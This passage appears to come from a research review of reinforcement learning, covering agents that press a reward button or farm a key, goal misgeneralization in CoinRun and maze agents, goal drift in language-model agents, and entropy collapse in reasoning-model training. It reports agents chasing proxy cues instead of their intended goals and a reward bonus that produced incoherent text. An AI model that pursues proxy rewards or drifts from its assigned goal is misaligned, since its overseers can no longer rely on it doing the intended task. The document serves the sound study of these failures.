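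The evidence is stronger in a second task, KeyCorridor, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. All 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and all 20 succeeded with the needs added. When the button was added as well, none succeeded, although Metoyer had predicted that six would. These agents could learn the task without guidance, so the button must have interfered with learning in some other way. The drowning-out explanation fits, but Metoyer could not isolate it. PPO also gives a small bonus for entropy, which might keep a policy near random when little else influences it. Metoyer did not vary this bonus and notes that its effect is untested.

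### Putting a price on the button

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, in DoorKey at the slower growth rate with normalization on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps on button | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

On a smaller grid, Metoyer could compute the best policy exactly. It never presses the button when the penalty per press is above about 0.011, and it presses once, at the start, when the penalty is just below that. The trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode at a penalty of 0.01, incurring a total penalty of about 0.27 for a reward that could never exceed 0.75.

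The recovery at 0.1 surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that about 3 runs would succeed and 17 would keep pressing. Every run solved the task, though more slowly than agents that had no button, and seven runs still averaged at least one press per episode. With that penalty, a random agent would lose about 9 points per episode, so there was strong pressure early in training to press less. Once the needs were no longer near zero, the key and the door could again earn enough reward to guide the agent.

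The sweep is weaker evidence about compulsion than it looks, because the agents faced the penalty from the beginning of training. The results therefore show what keeps the behaviour from forming. To test whether the behaviour persists under a penalty once it has formed, Metoyer would have had to train the agents without the penalty first and then introduce it.

Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards as a safer target because an agent gains nothing by pushing them to extremes. The cap did remove the incentive to abandon the task, as the calculations on 200 layouts confirm. It did not make the agent learn the task, because a learner that already has most of a capped reward gets little further direction from it. A cap is still worth having. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed, uncapped bonus for each event, agents in all 20 runs ended up picking up the key about 297 times per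 episode, and this time they gained from the loop, scoring roughly 77 points. The evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, so it shows that a bounded reward can fail in this way but not how often to expect it.

### Picking up the same key

The behaviour in Metoyer's experiments that looks most like compulsion came from agents without the button. Picking up the key relieves a need, so an agent can drop it and pick it up again, which Metoyer calls farming. With normalization on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster:

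| Growth of needs per step | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

At a growth rate of 1/20, all ten runs counted as farming under the rule Metoyer had set in advance, and nine did under a later, stricter rule. In replays, these agents spent about half their actions or more on picking up and dropping, and tried to pick something up well over a hundred times per episode. The need to pick things up stayed low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. The agents lost between 1.3 and 1.5 points per episode because of their needs, and no farming policy earned as much as the best solution on any of the 200 layouts.

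So the farmers meet the preference test, and unlike the agents with the button, they keep returning to one object. They did so even when needs grew faster, which makes neglecting the other two needs more harmful. But faster growth also increases the immediate reward for each pick-up. Four steps after the last one, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.2 and earns 0.04 if g is 1/20, but earns only 0.0006 if g is 1/160. Because the harm and the immediate reward rose together, comparing growth rates does not cleanly test whether greater harm deters the farmers.

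Metoyer tested whether agents farm because they start doing so before finding the goal and then never try anything better. Starting agents in the room with the goal early in training did not reduce farming, which occurred in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. Lack of experience with the goal is therefore not the whole cause, although starting next to the goal gives no practice at unlocking the door. Short-sightedness did not explain farming either. Metoyer's formula for how tempting the loop should be predicted that a lower discount factor would cut farming to at most two runs in ten, but it stayed at seven. Of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, including 5 about farming.

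Normalization mattered more than anything in the formula. At a growth rate of 1/40, agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with normalization and in none of 60 without it, and a later set of runs showed the same pattern. Because the habit depends on how the training software rescales its batches, it looks more like an artefact of the update rule than a strong attraction to the key. Turning normalization off doesn't work in every case, though, since agents trained on the task reward alone then learned nothing.

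In KeyCorridor, the agents stopped farming on their own. At the fastest growth rate, pick-ups peaked at a median of about 28 per episode early in training, then fell to between one and two as the agents learned the task, and every run without the button succeeded. Persistent farming has so far appeared only in DoorKey. Metoyer would have to stop the key from relieving the need after training to find out whether those agents are attached to the key or only to the relief it brings. Because the agents' networks receive the needs as input, the agents would have a fair chance of detecting the change at the next pick-up.

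## Do agents keep pursuing a cue that no longer brings reward?

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less once the food becomes worthless, but a rat with long practice tends to keep pressing as before. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) used such devaluation experiments to match these two behaviours to two kinds of reinforcement learning.

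### Stored values and plans

In the task, the rat presses a lever, which drops a pellet into a tray, and then goes to the tray to eat. A model-free agent stores one value for each action in each state. If the pellet is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the agent learns a value of 1 for both pressing the lever and going to the tray. A model-based agent stores what each action leads to and calculates values when it needs them, by following the chain from lever to tray to pellet.

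Now suppose the pellet becomes worthless. Once the model-based agent registers this, it puts 0 at the end of the chain, and pressing is worth 0 before it has touched the lever again. The model-free agent's numbers contain no record of what the reward was, so they stay the same until the agent collects a worthless pellet. Even then, the correction moves back only one step at a time. With a learning rate of 0.5, the values change like this:

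| Worthless pellets collected | Value of going to the tray | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The first worthless pellet doesn't change the agent's value for pressing the lever, because the update for pressing uses the value of going to the tray, which was still 1 when the agent pressed.

Experimenters test rats without delivering food, so the rats cannot learn its new value during the test, and compare them with rats whose food was not devalued. Long practice can make rats insensitive to devaluation, but rats that have learned two actions for two different foods still respond to it. Daw and colleagues suggest the brain relies on either planning or stored values, depending on which gives the more certain estimate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each step of looking ahead adds error.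 Stored values need more experience but no calculation, so long practice at a simple task favours them.

Policies trained with PPO or GRPO should usually behave like the model-free agent, because their action probabilities also do not record what the reward was. However, a network could learn to plan internally. An agent can also pass the test without planning if its input includes the outcome's current worth, as with Metoyer's agents with simulated needs.

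### The coin that moved

The best-known experiments on artificial agents move the reward from its usual place without changing its value. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, against a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

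Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. The reward was always for the coin, and the agent now does badly by that measure, so the reward was not misspecified.

An agent can often collect the coin without pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A policy that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent.

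Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent's value estimates explained its behaviour. PPO trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates the value of each state and helps to train the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. If the agent were pursuing the states its critic valued most, it should have stayed at the wall or come back, but its actions were closer to following a rule such as "keep moving right".

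Another of their experiments comes closer to sign-tracking, in which rats gnaw a lever that only signals food. Agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

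### The pull of an empty corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a related agent, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They tested it on 5,239 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it did not always go to the corner instead.

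Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted with 82.4% accuracy which way the agent went. Even when the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, the agent was more strongly drawn to cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, although that line might cross walls. This is what one would expect if the sight of the cheese triggered the pursuit, whereas an agent that weighed only the effort of getting there would respond only to the number of steps.

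The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese when it moved. To check that the agent used this signal, they replaced those channels' values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese, though this did not work for every location.

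They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the vector shouldn't be read as a measure of how much the agent wants the cheese. If it instead reflects seeing the cheese, adding it may do nothing because seeing something twice need not make it more attractive. In the salt experiment, by contrast, the lever looked the same as before and only its attractiveness changed.

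### How often cue and reward must separate

A few exceptions during training can prevent the error. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the mazes, however, agents still relied on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

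In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built new versions of the mazes and the keys task and varied the share of training levels that broke the usual link between cue and reward. Agents with standard training kept going to the empty corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, and the threshold was similar in the keys task. When the false cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, agents stopped following it once 1% of levels were exceptions.

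Their proof explains why an agent may keep following the cue even when cue and reward separate in a few training levels. Suppose the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two separate in 1% of levels. An agent that always follows the cue then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.01. If training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best, it can end with the agent still following the cue in every level.

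But the same agent may get no reward on the exceptional levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. When 1% of levels in the corner task were exceptions, all of these methods worked where standard training failed. The strongest method worked at every non-zero share of exceptions tested, down to 0.001%, but it relied on a program that solved each level to find the best score. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training on the keys task, where agents rarely achieved a high score by chance.

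### Old goals in newer agents

Agents can also stay attracted to an earlier goal after training on a new one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 maze agents to reach one coloured shape and then another, and compared them with agents trained on a single goal. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Agents trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still favoured diamonds and blue objects.

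Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training changes only the values of the features it rewards. If all features are equally easy to learn and training continues until the goal is worth 1, an agent trained on a blue diamond values blue at 0.5 and diamonds at 0.5. If it is then trained on a red cross, red and crosses each gain 0.5, and the blue diamond keeps its full value. If the second goal is instead a blue cross, it starts at 0.5 because it is blue. Training splits the remaining 0.5 between the two features, leaving blue at 0.75 and crosses at 0.25. The old feature limits learning about the new one, much as a light that already predicts food blocks learning about a tone presented with it. The trained agents showed the same pattern.

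This persistence is not evidence of compulsion, because the old goal was absent from the second stage and the agents never experienced reaching it without a reward. In the model, an unrewarded object that is present loses value in proportion to the probability that the agent chooses it, so an agent that seldom went to the old object during the second stage would keep most of its attraction to it.

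There is less evidence on language models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned from reward when to use a search tool. In training, a formatting tag in the prompt tended to accompany tasks that required a search. When 80% or more of the tagged prompts were search tasks, the agents also searched on mathematics problems that carried the tag. At 70% or less, this effect largely disappeared. Exceptions in 20% of tagged prompts therefore did not stop agents from relying on the cue, whereas 2% was enough to greatly reduce that reliance in CoinRun, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

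A language model's goals can also drift without any change to its weights. In *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, agents first pursued an interim goal and then had to return to their main one. The longer the interim phase lasted, the further they strayed from the main goal. Their earlier actions were still in the text they were reading, so they may have been continuing the pattern of those actions.

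The older findings therefore hold in newer small agents, but only when the cue predicts reward almost perfectly in training. There are still few comparable tests on large language models.

### A different goal or a habit?

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal and an agent with a cue-driven habit would both run past the coin. The CoinRun result fits habit well, because moving right takes little more than one rule and the agent did not stop where the coin used to be. The maze agent is harder to explain as habit. Every maze was new and had only one direct route between any two squares, so reaching the cheese or the corner took a different series of turns each time. Changing the agent's internal signal also redirected it, which suggests that it was steering towards a location.

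Brown and Young's agents also chose consistently. Excluding near-ties, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs. This consistency rules out erratic behaviour but fits both explanations, since an agent drawn to cues would also consistently choose the stronger one.

Langosco and colleagues proposed calculating how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some goal, and comparing that with how probable it is if the agent follows a fixed rule linking what is in front of it to a move. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old position was about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the fixed rule. A path that wandered until it met a memorized route was about 20 times as probable under the fixed rule. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes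 impractical in larger environments.

Persistence alone does not show that an agent would keep pursuing a cue after learning that it no longer brings reward. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory of earlier frames, and their weights were frozen during these tests, so an agent pressed against the wall could not learn that the wall no longer brought reward.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) argue in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an intervention can decide between rival theories only if they predict different results. They propose a devaluation experiment in which the reward silently drops to zero or the experimenter tells the agent that it has. Blocking the agent's usual route would add a second contrast, between habit and wanting.

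To test for compulsion, researchers could repeat Brown and Young's second stage with the old object still in the maze but unrewarded, alongside a new, rewarded one. They would need to make sure each agent visited both many times. If an agent kept returning to the old object while training continued, but a fresh network given the same experience did not, neither a frozen policy nor a lack of experience could explain the behavior.

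## What happens to exploration when language models are trained on reward?

A language model can answer a question in many ways before anyone trains it on reward. Researchers can therefore measure how much of this variety the training removes, and check whether any of the lost variety was useful.

### A curve with a ceiling

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and kept falling towards zero, while validation scores rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the shares were 94% and 93%.

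A simple formula described how a model's score R varied with its entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy H reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and the score reaches its ceiling, b − a. Before that point, the model can still gain a(exp(H) − 1). If a model starts at 0.3 nats and loses 73% of its entropy, the formula implies that it has already made 76% of its predicted total gain.

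Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict scores over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms produced the same curve on a 7-billion-parameter model.

A close fit does not show that a model has to give up entropy to improve. Entropy and scores both change fast and then level off, so many smooth curves with two free coefficients would probably fit them. A better test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether scores still rise. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes such a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook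 a model trained without the bonus.

The ceiling can also rise if training restrains the updates most responsible for falling entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, gives results for a method that does this. Once entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under this method was more than ten times higher. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Cui and colleagues limit the formula to training without such measures, and note that other groups saw different patterns with other models or with data from another policy.

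The relation between entropy and scores also varies between tests. *Revisiting Entropy* measured their rank correlation, which is −1 if scores always rise as entropy falls and +1 if the two always rise or fall together. For average accuracy, the correlation was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, 0.05 on the 2025 AIME and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. The ceiling is therefore best treated as a forecast for one model, dataset and training recipe.

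There is a mathematical reason to expect a plateau, though. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without entropy control, the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. A model with almost no entropy therefore gets very small updates, even if its answers are still poor. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a GRPO run that fits this account. The model had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and learning then stagnated.

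### Collapse and explosion in recent runs

Xu and colleagues' 2026 logs show the same early drop. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, entropy started near 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a slower decline in entropy in an agent that answers questions by searching for information. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became more alike and earned similar rewards, so learning stalled.

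These numbers are averages per token, so they allow more variation than they seem to. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so an average of 0.070 nats over 500 tokens comes to 35 nats, the same as choosing among about a quadrillion equally likely texts. The average does not measure how much of that variation was in how the agent searched.

Verma first tried to prevent the collapse by giving the agent a bonus for entropy. A small bonus was too weak to prevent it, while a large one caused an entropy explosion, in which the model spread its probability over so many tokens that its text became incoherent. No fixed bonus worked for a whole run, because the pressure towards collapse changed during training. The explosion is a case of misspecified reward, since the bonus rewarded uncertainty whether or not the agent discovered anything.

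A later version of the agent avoided both failures, with entropy falling slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64. Verma reports that this slow decline helped, citing accuracy gains of 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another between steps 500 and 750. But each validation set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three more correct answers on the first and two on the second. On sets of 500 questions, the step-750 scores were 35.0% and 55.6%, well below the 41.7% and 66.7% measured on the smaller sets. The logs show that entropy can be kept from collapsing, but they are weak evidence about how much it should fall.

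Training can also break down suddenly after a long period of success. In one run by Yu and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, the model could learn nothing from most groups of attempts.

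### One attempt or many

Researchers test whether training removes useful answers by comparing models' pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it within k attempts. When k is large, this chance can be high even if the model rarely produces a correct solution.

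On a test of two problems, a model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time before training. Training might then raise the first rate to 90% and lower the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt per problem, but the base models they started from overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. The trained models' solutions were also already reasonably probable under the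 base models. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones.

Lucky guesses could explain part of how the base models caught up. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

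The crossover looks smaller in 2026 results and depends more on the number of attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems and on MATH500. The table shows its results beside those from Yu and colleagues' GRPO runs.

| Source | Model and test | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
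| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.0% → 19.3% | 30.0% → 40.0% (16 attempts) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1% → 84.4% | 82.9% → 94.7% (16 attempts) |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 48.6% → 63.8% | 92.8% → 93.0% (64 attempts) |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 36.0% → 71.8% | 94.8% → 93.0% (64 attempts) |

The trained models were still well ahead at 16 attempts and about level at 64. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks with up to 256 attempts. Ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved by an average of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the models became much more reliable and lost little or no coverage, although they may have stopped solving some problems and started solving others.

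### Can training find new solutions?

Studies of prolonged training, of which ProRL is the best known, report that reward can lead a model to solutions its base model did not produce. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. Much of the gain came from better formatting, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

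The two sides may be describing different amounts of training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles, so they knew exactly how often each model would try a given action. In these puzzles a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. Occasionally the rule has changed and only another tool works, so after two failures with the key, switching is the better choice.

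Reward training taught the model to switch at the right time if the base model already switched often enough. When the base model's training text showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and reward training cut the already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. But with four or eight times as much reward training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

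One number, which they could calculate before training, predicted which runs would succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of using the rare action and winning, G groups of N attempts should include about

G × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

groups with at least one such win. About 35 of these groups gave a run even odds of learning the action, 10 gave it a one-in-ten chance and 80 a nine-in-ten chance. If a strategy wins in 0.1% of attempts, a model trained with groups of 16 would need about 2,200 groups to reach even odds. The threshold moves with the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, and all the models here had at most 85 million parameters, so 35 is not a constant to apply elsewhere.

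These results explain how a short run could seem to show that training only strengthens existing behavior, while a longer run from the same model leads it to adopt a behavior it almost never showed before. They also complicate the idea that a model can learn only what it has already done on the same kind of problem. In nearly all the runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative on more or less every rule or on none. In one run, it never tried the alternative on a particular rule during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general skill from other rules.

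Outside help can also get models past this limit. Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before continuing with ordinary GRPO. After three such rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for their base models. This gain shows that models can learn to solve more problems, but it does not show that reward alone would have been enough, because the teacher's solutions supplied the missing ideas.

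If a trained model never solves a problem in hundreds of attempts, but its base model sometimes did, it nearly meets the sampling test on that problem. These experiments give no evidence of an attraction to the wrong answer, because the update rule alone can make a rare solution disappear. The models also earned more reward overall than before training, so the loss of these solutions is better described as a side effect of useful learning than as reward capture.

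### Less variety in open-ended writing

Researchers have also found that models trained on human preferences produce less varied writing. This narrowing is harder to justify as convergence than narrowing in mathematics, because a request for a story has no right answer. One possible cause is lost exploration. Another is that raters prefer typical text, in which case the narrowing reflects their preferences.

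The optimum under a penalty for leaving the reference policy shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a rater's score for a text y is its quality q plus a bonus for being typical, α ln π_ref(y). Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The taste for typical text raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common texts more common and rare ones rarer. Take three kinds of story of equal quality that the reference model writes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, their optimal shares are 78%, 20% and 2%. Without the taste for typical text, they would stay at 60%, 30% and 10%.

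As with the grader who slightly favoured one style, more exploration would not restore the variety. We can distinguish the two explanations by having the reward model score good examples of the kinds of story that disappeared. If the model has merely stopped sampling those kinds, they should score as highly as the kinds that survived. If raters' taste is the cause, they should score lower even when their quality is the same.

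### When lower entropy helps

Much of the entropy that training removes comes from wrong answers. In a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones and accounted for most of the early drop in entropy. Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same questions in 12 trained models. Wrong answers had higher token entropy in all 12, and the difference was statistically clear in 10.

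A model can also finish with low entropy because it explored well earlier. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a method that has a model reason in several languages during training. The model's entropy started well above that of ordinary GRPO and later settled below it, and the method performed best overall.

Some methods go further and reward the model for being certain, without checking whether its answers are right. This can improve accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, always choosing the most likely answer would raise its accuracy from 40% to 100%. If one of the wrong answers were the most likely, the same change would lower its accuracy to zero. The method therefore depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. This may explain why, in *Diagnosing Unsupervised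 RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models that were better at mathematics before such training generally took longer to collapse.

A model can also become overconfident even as its accuracy improves. *Revisiting Entropy* reports that GRPO raised the probability a model gave to both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap between them. When the researchers pushed entropy down further, the overconfidence got worse.

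Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model gains from sharpening alone. Without changing the base model's weights, they used a sampling method that raises its probability for each whole answer to the fourth power, which favours answers that were already likely. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after training on reward. The number of problems solved within eight attempts fell from 408 to 400. There was no consistent gain on AIME, although the sampler had trouble with long answers and often produced no answer. In these models at least, sharpening explains only a small part of what training achieves.

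### A few decisive tokens

The preceding text nearly determines most tokens in an answer. At a few, often called forking tokens, the model could plausibly continue in several ways, such as starting a calculation or checking an assumption. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a small minority of high-entropy tokens accounts for most of the gains from training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* likewise found that learning concentrates on a small set of such tokens late in training, when scores improve slowly.

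Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by having the base model write the answers, but using the trained model's most likely next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of training's gain on the AIME problems. The positions where the models disagree need not be those with the highest entropy, and each replacement also influences everything the base model writes afterwards. With the replacements, answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

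Training reduced the variety in how the model began its answers, and this improved its accuracy. Across 16 answers to the same problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model used only 3.2, typically starting with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

Making firm choices was not enough alone, though. With the same opening, inserting the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed brought accuracy to only 14.7%. Inserting the trained model's choices instead raised it to 18.4%, so the choice of token at those points mattered most.

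The combined model also kept more variety than the trained one. Within 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Simply mixing in answers from the base model does not explain this gain. A mixture of complete answers from the base and trained models, in proportions that gave the same accuracy on one attempt, solved only 61.45%. Running two models at every token takes more computation, but the result shows that most of the improvement from training is possible without most of the loss of variety.

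Average entropy can be misleading if a small share of tokens carries most of the important choices. Suppose an answer has 40 forks with an entropy of 1 nat each and 960 other tokens with 0.1 nats each, for an average of 0.136. Removing every choice at the forks lowers the average by 29%, to 0.096. It would be harmless to remove all the variation elsewhere, since every fork would stay open, but the average would fall by 71%, to 0.040.

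### Does token entropy measure exploration of strategies?

Token entropy partly reflects how varied a model's responses are. *Revisiting Entropy* found that models with lower entropy gave less diverse responses. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compared three ways of preparing a model before training it on reward. The version with the highest entropy was behind on single attempts at geometry problems. With 16 attempts, it led one of the other versions by 5.2 points and the third by 2.0, though the smaller lead could have been chance.

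Yu and colleagues measured strategies more directly. They sampled answers to 200 problems, had a language model group the valid correct ones by main solution method, and checked the groupings against human judgments. They then calculated an effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is now the entropy over methods instead of tokens. For example, a model that solves a problem by three methods 60%, 30% and 10% of the time has 2.5 effective strategies. If training shifts the shares to 90%, 9% and 1%, it has 1.4, or 58% of the original number.

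They trained models with six variants of the same basic method, and every variant reduced the effective number of strategies. Three of them, applied to the 3-billion-parameter model, show how loosely this loss is tied to token entropy:

| Training method | Token entropy | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 64 attempts | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GTPO | Near zero after a quarter of training | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
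| Clip-Cov | Among the lowest at the end | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| KL-Cov | Higher late in training | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

GTPO and Clip-Cov both ended with low token entropy, but GTPO lost about four times as large a share of its strategies. KL-Cov kept more entropy than Clip-Cov but slightly fewer strategies. Of the three methods, only GTPO solved clearly fewer problems in 64 attempts. Across all the methods tested, the rank correlation between the share of strategies kept and success in 64 attempts was 0.81 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger. These correlations need to be replicated because they come from only six methods for the smaller model and five for the larger, each trained once.

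Token entropy is therefore a useful warning sign when it falls to almost zero early in training, but a poor measure of how many strategies remain. For agents, researchers can look at actions instead of counting strategies. In four of Verma's failed runs, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward dropped. *ENVS* (2026) measured entropy over the actions of computer-use agents, treating actions as the same if they shared a type and had roughly the same target location on the screen. An agent trained on reward used a narrower range of actions than the model it started from.

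## Do language models pursue reward in ways that resemble addiction?

Losing a rare solution during training narrows a model's range of solutions without drawing it towards a worse one. Other experiments test whether language models are drawn towards worse options when they grade their own work, play slot machines or choose among specially made images. Some of these experiments train models on reward and compare the results with and without an incentive. The rest only prompt models that have finished training, so they can show how the models behave but not whether reward caused the behaviour.

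### Models that grade their own work

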